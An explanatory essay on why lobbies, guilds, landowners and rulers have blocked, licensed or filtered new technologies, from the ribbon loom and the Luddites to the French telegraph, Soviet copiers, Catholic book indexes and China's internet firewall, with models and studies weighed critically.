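Comin and Hobijn (2006) present a model of lobbying in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, suppose one firm makes a machine that costs 10 to produce. Next year a rival will bring out a machine that also costs 10 but does 1.6 times as much work, so the work of one old machine will cost only 6.25. The established firm cannot match that price and would lose all its customers.

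The established firm has one advantage, because its rival does not yet exist and cannot lobby. It can use this year to offer the government money for a regulation that adds 10 to the cost of every new machine. The same work would then cost 12.5 by the new method. The established firm could charge just under 12.5, keep its customers and, if it sells 1,000 machines, earn almost 2,500, which is the most it would pay for the regulation. The protection lasts only a year, because the rival then learns to make the new machine for 4. Even with the regulation, the work then costs 8.75 by the new method, and the old machine disappears.

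The government also has a minimum price, which must cover the trouble and legal risk of passing the regulation and any votes it loses. Suppose that holding office is worth 4,000 a year to the government for the next two years. In a dictatorship with weak courts, the regulation might cost it 1,000 and put nobody's position at risk, so any payment between 1,000 and 2,500 suits both sides. In a democracy with effective courts, the regulation might cost 1,500 and bring a one-in-four chance of losing office, an expected loss of another 2,000. The government would then want at least 3,500, which is more than the firm can afford.

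Lobbying fails even in the dictatorship if the new machine is good enough. If it did four times the work, that work would cost 5 even with the regulation, and the old machine could not match that price at a profit. Lobbying also fails if many small firms make the old machine, because competition leaves them no profits to offer the government. Comin and Hobijn therefore expect lobbies to delay a technology only if it is a modest improvement on an established rival, a few producers control that rival, and the government is cheap to influence.

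In this model, a government may lose office for blocking a technology but never for allowing one, so it has no reason to ban a technology unless someone pays it to.

### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

In a 2009 study, Comin and Hobijn tested these predictions on 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. The technologies include spindles, steelmaking processes, telephones, television, personal computers, robots, railways, cars, aircraft and steamships. They first sorted the technologies by whether each had a close rival when it appeared. The Bessemer converter, for example, made five tons of steel in about half an hour, while the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds, so crucible steelmakers could not have kept it out. Steamships were only a fifth faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893, so owners of sailing ships stood to gain from delaying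 them. They counted rail freight as having a close rival only in countries with usable waterways.

Nobody kept records of lobbying across two centuries, so Comin and Hobijn instead use four features of a government that should make a ban easier or harder for lobbies to get: how independent its legislature is, how efficient its courts are, how democratic it is, and whether the military runs it. They treat an independent legislature as easier to lobby, because it answers to nobody else when it passes a regulation. If lobbies slow technology down, these features should matter more for technologies with a close rival than for those without one.

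All four did, and in the expected direction. Most of the adoption figures are logarithms, so the estimates convert roughly into percentages. Relative to their effects on technologies without a rival, military rule was associated with about 63% less use of technologies that had one, and each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale with about 14% more. Comin and Hobijn calculate that the four effects together amount to half of the variation in how widely countries used technologies with a rival.

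That calculation is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Adding the four effects to the analysis raises the share of variation it explains only from 23% to 24%. Each extra point of democracy went with about 10% less use of technologies that had no rival, although the theory implies no difference. For technologies with a rival, the two effects nearly cancel out, so democracies used them about as much as other countries did. The study finds a difference between the two groups of technologies, but part of it comes from those without a rival, which lobbies were not supposed to affect.

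The difference also depends partly on which countries are in the data. When Comin and Hobijn allow for lasting differences between countries in each group of technologies, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half and could be due to chance, but the effect of an independent legislature remains. Military regimes make up only about 2% of the sample, so the results for them depend heavily on a few episodes. The measure of court efficiency comes from the early 1980s but is applied to two centuries. The sample also leaves out Russia, China and the Ottoman Empire, where historians most often suspect blocking, so it cannot show what lobbies did there.

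A dictator's fear of his subjects might produce the same pattern as lobbying. The technologies with a close rival include telephones, mobile phones, cars and radio, which help people meet and organise. Those without one include new kinds of steel and industrial robots, which do not. Comin and Hobijn's results hold when they count radio and television among the technologies without a powerful rival, which weakens this objection. But telephones and cars are still counted as having a close rival, so the design cannot show whether resistance came from people who stood to lose income or from rulers who feared losing power.

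### Cartels in Japan and boats in China

The study's historical cases include direct examples of lobbying. Japan put cotton spinning under its Major Industries Control Law in December 1931, after demands from older producers with less efficient equipment. The law allowed the government to limit each mill's output. From late 1935, the government set tighter limits on spindles installed since November 1932, and the tightest on the newest ones. In cement, a few companies with more modern machinery left the industry's cartel in order to expand. The cartel asked the government to enforce its limits on them, and the minister agreed in December 1934. Comin and Hobijn attribute such measures to the military governments that ran Japan from 1932, but by their own dates, the cotton producers had won protection before military rule began.

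Comin and Hobijn also blame the slow arrival of railways in China on boat owners and on officials who profited from carrying the rice tribute by canal. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits or kept the lines off good ground. China had only 829 km of track at the end of the nineteenth century. Spain, which they say had no navigable rivers to support a rival trade, had 13 times as much. This evidence is weaker because Chinese officials also distrusted railways for being promoted by foreigners. In 1877 they bought and dismantled the country's first line, which British merchants had built near Shanghai without permission.

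### The ribbon loom and the Luddites

A guild was an association of craftsmen or merchants, usually with a legal monopoly of its trade in one town. The 2005 version of the study, by Comin and Hobijn, opens with a list of technologies that guilds and crowds attacked. In 1561, for example, Nuremberg's council acted against Hans Spaichl, a coppersmith who had improved the lathe, because the red-metal turners' guild wanted it to.

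Lists of cases in which people resisted new technology need checking. Comin and Hobijn repeat a claim that the scribes of Paris delayed printing there by 20 years, but Paris had a press in 1470, when only a handful of towns outside Germany did. They date the destruction of Richard Arkwright's spinning mill near Chorley to 1768, but it happened in 1779. They also report that the council of Danzig had the inventor of the ribbon loom secretly drowned in 1579, a story that comes from an Italian book printed in 1636.

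The later history of the ribbon loom is better documented. The loom wove several ribbons at once, so one worker could replace many. Ribbon weavers across Germany demanded a ban, and Cologne imposed one in 1676. In 1685 the emperor prohibited the loom throughout the Holy Roman Empire, and a later emperor renewed the order in 1719. Hamburg's council had a loom burned in public. Saxony did not allow the loom until 1765.

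The weavers won because their opponents were weak and the town councils depended on the guilds. Guildsmen often sat on the councils, and a town with hundreds of unemployed craftsmen had to feed them or face a riot. But a council could not enforce its ban outside its territory. Around 1670, a Basel merchant brought the loom from the Netherlands, and the city council sided with the merchants against the guild. Basel was no longer part of the Empire, so the order of 1685 did not apply there, and ribbon-making became the city's most important industry. This case fits Mokyr's argument about rival states well.

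Historians disagree about how often guilds blocked new technology. S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds did more to pass on skills than to suppress inventions, while Sheilagh Ogilvie has emphasised how often they defended their members' privileges in ways that harmed everyone else. Disputes leave more documents than quiet adoption does, so a list of bans cannot show how common such blocking was.

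The Luddites had a much harder task, because they had to persuade a national Parliament in which they had no votes. In Yorkshire, the leading Luddites were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. A law from the 1550s prohibited the gig mill, one of the machines that threatened them. The croppers paid lawyers and petitioned Parliament to enforce this law, but Parliament suspended the old woollen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

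The attacks on machines began in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade in 1811 and soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The stocking-makers had used frames for two centuries, and objected mainly to low pay and to employers who made cheap, badly finished stockings on wide frames. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. A bill to regulate the stocking trade passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

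British officials had given their reasons as early as 1779, when Lancashire's magistrates resolved after the attack on Arkwright's mill that the machines had benefited the country and that banning them would only move them abroad. A town council run by weavers might accept that loss, but the men who governed Britain owned land, lent money to the state and had no income from cropping cloth. They had little to gain from helping the croppers.

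### How landowners gain from cheap labour

Landowners are a more powerful group, because in many countries they ran the government. New industry can hurt them by competing for their workers, even if it doesn't compete with anything they sell.

Acemoglu's *A Simple Model of Inefficient Institutions* (2006) shows how landowners can profit from holding manufacturers back. Suppose a labourer is worth 10 a year to a landowner, after other costs, and 12 to a manufacturer. Employers together want more workers than there are, so they bid the wage up to 10. At that wage, landowners make no profit on their workers, while manufacturers make 2 on each.

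Landowners control the government and put a 50% tax on what manufacturers produce. Manufacturers keep only half their revenue, so they also buy less equipment. If equipment and labour matter equally in production, a worker's value to a manufacturer falls by three quarters, from 12 to 3. The wage falls to 3, and landowners make 7 on each worker. Landowners gain even if officials waste all the tax revenue, because their gain comes from lower wages.

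The same landowners would also keep better technology from the manufacturers. If a new machine raised a worker's value in manufacturing from 12 to 16, the wage would rise from 3 to 4 despite the tax, and the landowners' profit per worker would fall to 6. In a country with so many spare workers that wages did not respond, landowners who wanted only tax revenue would instead want manufacturers to have the best machines available, so that there was more to tax.

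In Acemoglu's model, the tax rate landowners prefer also depends on how much of the revenue reaches them. Suppose estates employ half of all workers. Landowners then prefer a rate of 67% if they receive all the revenue, 75% if half of it is lost on the way, and 83% if three-quarters is lost. A government that wanted only revenue would choose 50%. Landowners therefore have more reason to let manufacturers prosper when they receive more of the revenue. Acemoglu's related article, *Institutions, Factor Prices, and Taxation*, notes that an elite would gain more from direct taxation, where it is feasible, than from holding down wages.

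Fear of losing power reverses this result. If richer manufacturers are more likely to take over the government, landowners will tax them more heavily than they would just to raise revenue, to keep them poor. A better tax system then strengthens this motive, because the government can collect more and controlling it becomes more valuable.

In Iceland under Danish rule, both protecting income and keeping political control may have been motives for blocking a new industry. Lecture notes from MIT's *Success and Failure of Nations* (2012) describe how Denmark cooperated with the island's leading farmers to hold back fishing. A fishing industry would have drawn away the labourers the farmers needed. The Danes wanted the farmers' support and had reason to fear that coastal towns might attract foreigners and make the island harder to control. Either motive could have led to the same policy, so the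 policy alone isn't evidence of which was stronger.

### Landowners and schools

Landowners can also slow industry by opposing public schools. Oded Galor, Omer Moav and Dietrich Vollrath (2009) argue that schooling raises a worker's output much more in industry than in farming. Manufacturers therefore gain from public schools, while landowners pay taxes for them and then lose workers to the towns. A landowner who also owns factories might gain on balance, so opposition should be strongest where a few people own most of the land and have little other wealth.

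Galor and his colleagues tested this on American states in the early twentieth century, when public high schools were spreading. States where large farms held more of the land later spent less on education. Poor schools might have caused unequal landholding, or something else might have caused both, so they looked for changes in landholding that had nothing to do with schools. Cotton suited large plantations and grows only in certain climates, so changes in its national price relative to corn affected land concentration more in some states than in others. The increases in concentration predicted from these price changes still went with lower spending on schools. The result depends on the assumption that cotton prices affected schools only through landholding. This is questionable in the South, where cotton also shaped the demand for child labour and where white officials deliberately underfunded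 schools for Black children.

Francesco Cinnirella and Erik Hornung (2016) studied the counties of nineteenth-century Prussia, where local communities paid for most schooling. Fewer children attended school where large estates held more of the land. To rule out reverse causation, they used soil texture, which influenced farm size long before village schools existed, and they also followed the same counties over time. The effect was strong early in the century and had shrunk considerably by its end.

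They treat large estates as a sign of where serfdom had been strong. The decline could therefore mean that landlords stopped obstructing schools, or that free peasants had more reason to educate their children once they could keep what they earned. Only the first explanation would count as resistance by landowners. Prussia also had one of the highest rates of schooling in Europe despite its powerful landlords, so their local influence did not determine national policy.

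Both studies support the idea that landowners' interests affected schooling, but neither has direct evidence of landowners' reasons. They may have opposed schooling because educated labourers could leave for the city, or because they could read political pamphlets. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler is more likely to block technology when schooling is low, so landowners who underfunded schools to keep their labourers could have made political blocking more likely without intending it.

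### Testing the two accounts against each other

Acemoglu and Robinson argue against the income explanation by claiming that economic losers without power cannot block technology and that those with power would rather tax it. Their own explanation therefore leads to different predictions about what happens when a government can tax the gains or when somebody offers compensation, and about who asks for a ban.

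| | If the blockers fear losing income | If the blockers fear losing power |
|---|---|---|
| The government can tax the gains easily | Rulers accept the technology, but guilds and firms still oppose it | Rulers may still refuse it, since they may not be the ones who collect the tax |
| The winners offer compensation | Payment can work if the losers can enforce it | Payment fails, because losing power means losing the means to enforce it |
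| The ban begins | With petitions from the threatened trade | With the ruler or his police |
| Exemptions go to | Existing producers | Politically reliable users |

The claim about taxes holds much better for rulers than for other groups. A king who taxes ribbon looms gets the money, but a ribbon weaver does not, and neither does an old cement company, so they need a ban to protect their income. Cologne could have taxed the loom but prohibited it, probably because the weavers had influence over the council but no claim on its treasury. This leaves a sizeable gap in Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, because a group can have enough influence to obtain a ban, face no threat to that influence, and still prefer the ban to a tax.

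Governments sometimes protected an old business even when they could collect money from a new one. Japan's Ministry of Railways, which ran trains, faced growing competition from buses and lorries in 1930 and prepared a bill that would allow it to take over motor transport services. The ministry had income to protect and no reason to think that buses threatened the state.

Compensation supports the distinction between income and power more clearly. In 1833 Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies and paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual budget. Prussia's landlords lost their peasants' compulsory labour after 1807, and under an edict of 1811 many peasants had to give them a third or a half of their land in return. Neither reform introduced a machine, but both show that governments could buy out people who were losing income. The slave owners had allies in Parliament,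 and the landlords remained the most powerful group in the Prussian countryside, so both could expect the state to keep its promises. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) argues that a ruler who gives up power cannot expect the same, because his successors cannot bind themselves to their promises.

Compensating economic losers is still difficult. Comin and Hobijn point out that the maker of a new technology could pay the established firm not to lobby, but that the contract would be hard to enforce. The economist Gordon Tullock observed in 1975 that the first owners of a privilege take most of the profit when they sell it. Someone who has paid £100,000 for a taxi licence earns only an ordinary return on it but loses the whole £100,000 if the city abolishes licences, so he will fight abolition as hard as an owner making large profits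 would. Compensating all the losers may therefore require more than the winners are willing to pay.

The historical cases differ in who asked for the ban. Weavers, cement producers and boat owners sought protection from governments that had shown little interest in the technology. The Luddites also sought protection, but the government sent soldiers against them. Francis I of Austria, if the reported remark is genuine, refused steam railways on his own initiative while a leading banker was ready to pay for one. Lost income explains the Russian case better than Acemoglu and Robinson allow, because the most determined opponents of Gerstner's railway included the head of a transport department that built canals. Comin and Hobijn would expect resistance in such a case, because the railway competed with waterways that had support in government.

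The political account explains an economy-wide slowdown better than the income account does, though its advantage is smaller than it first appears. A ruler who fears industry can hold back the whole economy, whereas each ban that a trade obtained covered one product, and most ended within a few generations. The income account can explain a general slowdown only if many trades obtain protection at once, as they do in the models of Bridgman and colleagues and of Parente and Prescott. Germany's guilds had protection in many trades for centuries, yet on Bairoch's estimates Germany had a larger industrial base per head in 1800 than Austria-Hungary or Russia. It also industrialised quickly after its governments abolished the guilds' monopolies in the nineteenth century.

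## Letting a technology in under state control

A ruler can often profit from a technology that worries him if he controls it, whereas a ribbon weaver had no use for a loom that replaced him and so wanted it banned. The ruler may reserve the technology for the state, license a few trusted people to use it, or open it to everyone and filter what it carries. In the legitimacy model of Coşgel and colleagues, a cap on use can earn a ruler more than either a ban or complete freedom, but only if he can enforce it cheaply.

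### The French optical telegraph

In 1793 the French revolutionary government adopted Claude Chappe's telegraph, a chain of towers within sight of one another, each with three jointed arms on its roof. An operator set the arms in a pattern, and the operator at the next tower read it through a telescope and copied it. *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field 1994) reports that the network had more than 530 stations in the 1840s and covered almost 5,000 km. In clear daylight a signal could pass through the 22 stations between Paris and Lille in about half a minute.

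With rare exceptions, only officials could send telegraph messages. The astronomer and politician Urbain Le Verrier told the National Assembly in 1850 that the telegraph let ministers learn of distant events almost at once and direct them before the masses heard the news and became frightened.

The state did not have to trust its operators with this news, because they could not read the messages they passed on. Most messages consisted of pairs of signals that stood for a page and a line in a codebook of 92 pages, with 92 phrases on each, and only the directors of the service knew the code.

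Two brothers named Blanc got round this to speculate on the Bordeaux exchange, where prices followed those in Paris after a delay of days. *1834* (Schneier, 2018) describes how their accomplice in Tours inserted a false signal that showed which way the Paris market had moved, followed by the signal for "ignore the last character". The clerk at the far end left the false signal out of the text, but a former operator watching a tower near Bordeaux could see it. The scheme ran from 1834 to 1836, when the man in Tours fell ill and confided in a friend. The court could not convict the brothers because no law covered what they had done.

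After the revolution of 1830, some people in France began to build their own telegraphs. The Strasbourg lawyer Mayer, in *Notice sur la télégraphie électrique en général* (1851), prints the law of 2 May 1837 that stopped them. Anyone who sent signals from place to place without permission, by machine or any other means, faced up to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs, and the court would have the equipment destroyed.

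Besides fear, limited capacity may partly explain the monopoly. Breguet and de Séré argue in *Télégraphie électrique* (1849) that the optical telegraph had made the monopoly necessary, whereas electric lines could carry both official and private messages. Breguet built the state's telegraph equipment and de Séré worked for its telegraph service, so they knew its limits. But a shortage of capacity explains only why the state kept its own towers to itself. The law of 1837 also banned private lines, which would have used none of that capacity.

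State control probably did the economy little harm while the telegraph was optical. Field points out that the towers were best suited to carrying information such as market prices, which mostly enriches whoever gets it first at other people's expense. Faster messages did more for growth by coordinating trains and the distribution of goods, but the towers were poor at that. Entrepreneurs elsewhere built a few lines, including one that reported ships between Cuxhaven and Hamburg from 1837 to 1848, though *Far Writer* (2016) treats these as exceptions.

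The electric telegraph increased the economic loss from France's state monopoly. By 1849 an English company was serving the public through 118 offices, and its London headquarters displayed shipping news and prices from the manufacturing towns. France had begun official electric service between Paris and Rouen in 1845, but the public could not use it. The law of 29 November 1850 opened the service to private customers from 1 March 1851. They had to prove their identity and write in ordinary, intelligible language. The director could refuse a message that threatened public order or morals, officials at the receiving end could withhold one, and the government could suspend private service on any line. A twenty-word telegram from Paris to Lille cost nearly 6 francs, more than a day's pay for a Paris workman.

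Five years after its first official electric line opened, France had moved from reserving the telegraph for the state to filtering private messages. Mayer notes that Prussia and the Netherlands could also suspend service, and that a British minister could take over the company's telegraphs a week at a time if he paid compensation.

### Copiers, typewriters and computers in the Soviet bloc

Communist governments allowed photocopiers and typewriters but tried to control their use. In 1953 the Soviet physicist Vladimir Fridkin built a photocopier, and colleagues at his Moscow institute soon came daily to copy articles from foreign journals. In 1957 the institute's security official had it removed because people might copy forbidden material, and workers broke it up. Soviet institutions later acquired many copiers but kept them in locked rooms, and staff had to get permission to use them and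 record what they copied. In 1983 Romania required typewriter owners to register their machines with the police and supply a sample of the type, so that investigators could trace a leaflet to the machine that typed it.

These rules are good evidence of political motives, because the state used the machines freely itself but worried about what other people would copy. Because of the rules, scientists lost time and read fewer foreign papers, but nobody has a reliable figure for the effect on output.

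Soviet controls on photocopiers were only partly effective because dissidents could copy banned works more slowly on typewriters, which citizens were allowed to own. They typed through several sheets of carbon paper to make multiple copies at once. If one typist made six copies and each reader made six more, the third round would produce 216 copies. Moscow dissidents circulated a news bulletin, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, this way from 1968 into the early 1980s. The Soviet authorities lifted most controls on photocopiers in 1989.

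The shortage of personal computers is a weaker case, because Soviet industry made computers badly and Western governments restricted their export to the bloc. One widely quoted estimate gives the Soviet Union about 200,000 personal computers in 1987, against some 25 million in the United States. Officials had reason to be wary of computers, since one with a printer can copy documents. But the Soviet government made computing a compulsory school subject in 1985, when most schools had no computers, and Poland sold Western home computers in its hard-currency shops. The two governments probably would not have done this if they had feared computers as much as copiers.

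### Licensing and censoring print in Europe

A licence lets a chosen person profit from a technology and gives him something to lose. In 1557 the English crown granted the Stationers' Company of London a near-monopoly of printing, with the right to search for illegal presses and destroy them. The printers did this policing at their own expense because illegal presses competed with them. A Spanish law of 1502 required a permit to print or import books. The rewards for a favoured printer could be large. According to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*, Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book.

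Licensing could not stop printers from working in secret, and Plantin himself had printed works for the leader of a secret sect. Catholic authorities therefore also published indexes of forbidden authors and books. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, and the first papal one followed in 1559.

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, used a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed up to 1650 to measure how well the indexes of banned books worked. They compared authors on each list with authors not on it, before and after its publication. For the Paris index, they looked at cities within 500 km of Paris over the three decades on each side of 1544. Before the ban, a listed author had a 2.3% chance of being published in a given city in a given decade. The ban cut that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to other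 authors. Publication of the two groups had followed similar trends until then, so the drop probably does not reflect fading interest in the banned books.

The fall was 2.1 points inside France and 1.3 points in nearby places outside it, though chance could explain the difference. Older histories report that the trade moved from Paris to Lyon and Holland. By the time of the first Roman index, a ban had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestant authors, though it still reduced the printing of other dissenters. The Spanish index also had almost no measurable effect, probably because the Inquisition had already kept such books off the presses. Measuring the fall in printing after a ban misses the effect of such earlier controls.

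Becker and colleagues also link censorship to the growth of cities. Cities where printing shifted more toward banned authors after 1550 had larger populations in 1600, by about 7.5% for each standard deviation of the shift. This is weak evidence that censorship slowed growth, because an open, well-connected city may have attracted both migrants and printers willing to publish banned authors. The study's formula also subtracts the later share of banned books from the earlier one, which would reverse the finding if it is not a misprint.

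Italy offers better evidence of the harm to scholarship. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected data on members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and counted their publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues. The median number of publications per published scholar fell from 93 in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749. In Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137 over the same period.

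In one model of the decline, each generation of authors learns from the books it can find, and printers choose between conformist and non-conformist work. Suppose 50 of every 100 new books are non-conformist and the censor removes nine of them. The next generation then reads 41 non-conformist books against 50 conformist ones, so it has less non-conformist work to build on and writes weaker non-conformist books. Printers choose fewer of these, the censor removes the same proportion again, and the non-conformist share keeps falling even though censorship is no stricter.

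They estimate that removing 18% of non-conformist books was enough to cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52% in 1470–1550 to 29% in 1680–1750. Without censorship, the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. About half of the loss came from talented people moving to safe subjects, as Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics for canon law. Falling incomes in Italy did about a quarter as much damage as censorship.

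The 43% comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the fall in printing after 1544. The simulation may overstate the effect of censorship because it includes few other causes of Italy's decline. The number of books is also a crude measure of knowledge, and Blasutto and de la Croix do not claim a direct link to economic growth. But their result suggests why a ruler might underestimate the harm censorship does, since he can count only the books he burns and not the ones that people never write.

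Printers felt the loss sooner. Becker and colleagues found that after most of the indexes, printers who had published newly listed authors became less likely than other printers to publish anything. Censorship in Venice was light until 1547. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano compare Venetian printers who had specialised in transgressive books with those who had not. Blasutto and de la Croix report that Comino and colleagues also found an effect on how much was published.

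### Keeping the internet and filtering it

Networks are easier to filter than books, because traffic passes through equipment that a government can control. Even so, some autocrats at first preferred to keep the internet out. In 1996 Burma's military government threatened people who owned an unlicensed modem with up to 15 years in prison. Helen Milner studied roughly 190 countries from 1991 to 2001 in *The Digital Divide* (2006) and found that the internet spread faster in democracies, even after she allowed for income and other differences. She argues that groups who expect to lose from the internet use political institutions to obstruct it, and that this is easier in an autocracy.

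That finding describes the internet's first decade of public use. Today almost everyone is online in autocracies such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China had 22.5 million users at the end of 2000, less than 2% of its population. By 2025 it had more than 1.1 billion, about 80%.

Since 1996 the Chinese government has required international internet traffic to go through gateways it controls. Equipment at these gateways, which foreigners call the Great Firewall, checks which site a user is trying to reach and breaks the connection if the site is on a blocklist. Within China, internet companies need licences and must delete forbidden posts themselves, so private firms do much of the policing, as the Stationers' Company did.

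The censors are selective. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before the censors reached them, then checked which were later deleted. The censors deleted large numbers of posts that might bring crowds together, but posts that attacked the government were no more likely to be deleted than others. A ruler would censor this way if he wanted to know what annoyed people but feared that they might act together.

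Filtering also seems to protect governments. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. Government approval fell where 3G arrived, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. In terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, censorship seems to prevent much of the damage the technology does to a ruler's incumbency advantage.

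A filter can work even when it is easy to evade. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free tools to get past the firewall. About half never used them, and hardly any of the others read the blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers paid students to read such news for a few months, many carried on after the payments stopped, and their views of the government became more critical. The filter had therefore worked partly because students did not know the value of the news it blocked.

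Sudden changes can undo this control. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that when China abruptly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users installed tools to regain access and then discovered other blocked sites. In November 2022, videos of protests against lockdowns spread faster than censors could delete them, and the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

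China's control of the internet has kept growing. In *A Wall Behind a Wall*, Mingshi Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the province of Henan ran its own firewall. Between late 2023 and early 2025, it blocked about 4.2 million web domains at one time or another, more than five times as many as they found on the national blocklist.

There is some evidence of the firewall's economic cost. Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang (2020) compared inventors in China with those in nearby places before and after China blocked Google in 2014. Chinese inventors drew on a narrower range of earlier technology, and the value of their patents fell by roughly 8%. That is a considerable loss for inventors, but small beside the gains from connecting a billion people to online payments, shops and maps. The firewall may even have helped some Chinese companies by keeping foreign rivals out.

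### Shutdowns

Governments that cannot filter the internet well sometimes shut it off, which amounts to a temporary ban. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, a record at the time. The review site Top10VPN estimated that government shutdowns cost nearly $20 billion in 2025. More than half of that was in Russia, equal to about half a percent of the country's annual output. The Russian authorities cut mobile internet repeatedly and said they were hindering Ukrainian drones. Such estimates multiply the value of online business by the length of the shutdown. They are probably too high where customers only postpone their purchases and too low where investors lose trust.

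Cutting off a network that people already depend on can be dangerous for a government. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young people already angry about corruption took to the streets, and police killed at least 19 of them on the first day. The prime minister resigned the next day, even though the government had lifted the ban. The same month, the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet for about two days, which grounded flights and closed banks. Iran's government survived a longer blackout, in which it cut most connections with the outside world for more than two weeks from 8 January 2026 as protests spread.

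Some governments now try to keep the profitable part of the internet running when they restrict the rest. In September 2025 Russia published a list of services that would keep working when it cut mobile internet, including state portals, large online shops and domestic social networks. Iran filters the internet for the public but gives some officials and journalists SIM cards with unfiltered access.

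### Has filtering ended the choice between growth and control?

The three methods leave the economy with very different shares of the gain.

| Method | What the ruler gains | What the economy loses | Where control leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving | Faster orders and earlier news than his subjects have | Nearly all private use | Corrupt operators, and substitutes such as carbon paper |
| Licensing | Fees, loyal producers and private policing | Competition, and the work of people who cannot get a licence | Secret work by licensed producers, and production abroad |
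| Filtering | Most of the tax revenue, and information about his subjects | Forbidden knowledge and the work people would have built on it | Evasion tools, and sudden surges that overwhelm the censors |

A ruler may prefer a filter to a ban even if the filter lets some dangerous uses through. Take the ruler who refused new machinery because it would cut his chance of keeping power from 90% to 50%. Suppose he could filter its dangerous uses and lose a tenth of the extra income, leaving him with 43.5 rather than 45. He would prefer this to a ban, which was worth 27 to him, as long as his chance of keeping power stayed above 62%. He might well accept more risk than under a ban for the extra revenue.

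China's experience suggests that the choice between adopting a technology and keeping control has become much less severe, at least for the internet. The Chinese government allowed mass adoption and kept its monopoly of power. But this is limited evidence that state control of the internet made the difference, because a regime with a capable state, a vast home market and fast growth might have survived an open internet too. Guriev and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare many countries.

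Filtering works when the government can separate the uses it fears from the economically valuable ones. A censor can allow online payments and block calls to protest. Censors in Italy had a harder task with scholarship, because the ideas they wanted to suppress were mixed with ones that later science needed. China's loss in patents after 2014 has the same cause. The firewall blocked a search engine's political content by blocking the whole search engine, which inventors also used.

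Filtering the internet also does not stop new technology from enriching a ruler's potential rivals, one of the dangers in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. China's internet companies made their founders very rich, and the government needed regulation as well as censorship to limit the founders' economic power. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, days after he had publicly criticised them. The listing would have been the largest in history. Officials spent the next two years reining in the big internet companies, whose market value fell sharply.

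Other governments can now buy internet filtering systems like those China spent decades building. Documents leaked in September 2025 showed that the Chinese company Geedge Networks had supplied such systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. A government that can buy a filter has less reason to forbid a network, but it still needs officials who can run the filter and domestic services that people are willing to use. Without these, it may have to choose between an open network and no network, as Nepal's government did when it found that it could no longer enforce a ban.

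## When rulers choose to adopt: foreign threats and secure power

Some rulers have adopted technology they were not sure they could control because they feared a foreign army more than their own subjects. Historians use the term defensive modernisation for adopting new technology and institutions in response to a foreign threat. Acemoglu and Robinson's model allows for it, since a ruler whose country falls behind may lose everything to an invader, and they apply the idea to Russia and Japan. They argue that landowners in Britain and Prussia accepted industry mainly because they felt secure in power at home.

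### Russia after the Crimean War

When Britain and France landed an army in the Crimea in 1854, Russia had no railway south of Moscow, so its troops' supplies crossed the steppe by cart. The British built a railway from their port to their siege lines in about seven weeks. Nicholas I died in March 1855, and a year later his son Alexander II accepted a peace that barred Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea.

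In January 1857 Alexander's government licensed a company of Russian and foreign bankers to build about 4,000 km of railway and guaranteed its shareholders a 5% return. Russia had 1,600 km of track in 1860, about 10,700 km in 1870 and 23,000 km in 1880. In 1861 Alexander freed more than 20 million serfs, peasants whom the law tied to private estates. In 1864 he set up elected local councils and independent courts with juries.

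The foreign threat and the ruler changed within two years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Railway policy changed less than it appears to have, because Nicholas I had ordered the Moscow line himself and had begun another towards Warsaw before the Crimean War. Serfdom is better evidence of a change of mind. Nicholas told his State Council in 1842 that serfdom was an evil, but that interfering with it then would be a greater one.

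Historians disagree about why Alexander II abolished serfdom. Alfred Rieber argued in 1966 that the army needed emancipation. A modern army trained many men for a few years each and recalled them in wartime, but a Russian serf became legally free when the army took him, so a reserve system would have emptied the estates of serfs. On this view, Alexander acted because of the foreign threat. He also told the Moscow nobility in 1856 that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait until it abolished itself from below, which suggests that he feared his own peasants too. He could free the serfs without ruining the landowners because the treasury paid them most of the price of the land that the peasants received, and set out to recover the money from the peasants over 49 years.

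Acemoglu and Robinson argue in their 2002 draft that later events confirmed the earlier fears of Russia's rulers, since industrialisation created the workers who struck in 1902–03 and carried out the revolution of 1905. There is good evidence that reform was dangerous. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen (2015) compared former serfs with other peasants and found a large increase in disturbances among the former serfs after emancipation in 1861. In October 1905 railway workers began a strike that paralysed the country, and Nicholas II had to promise an elected parliament.

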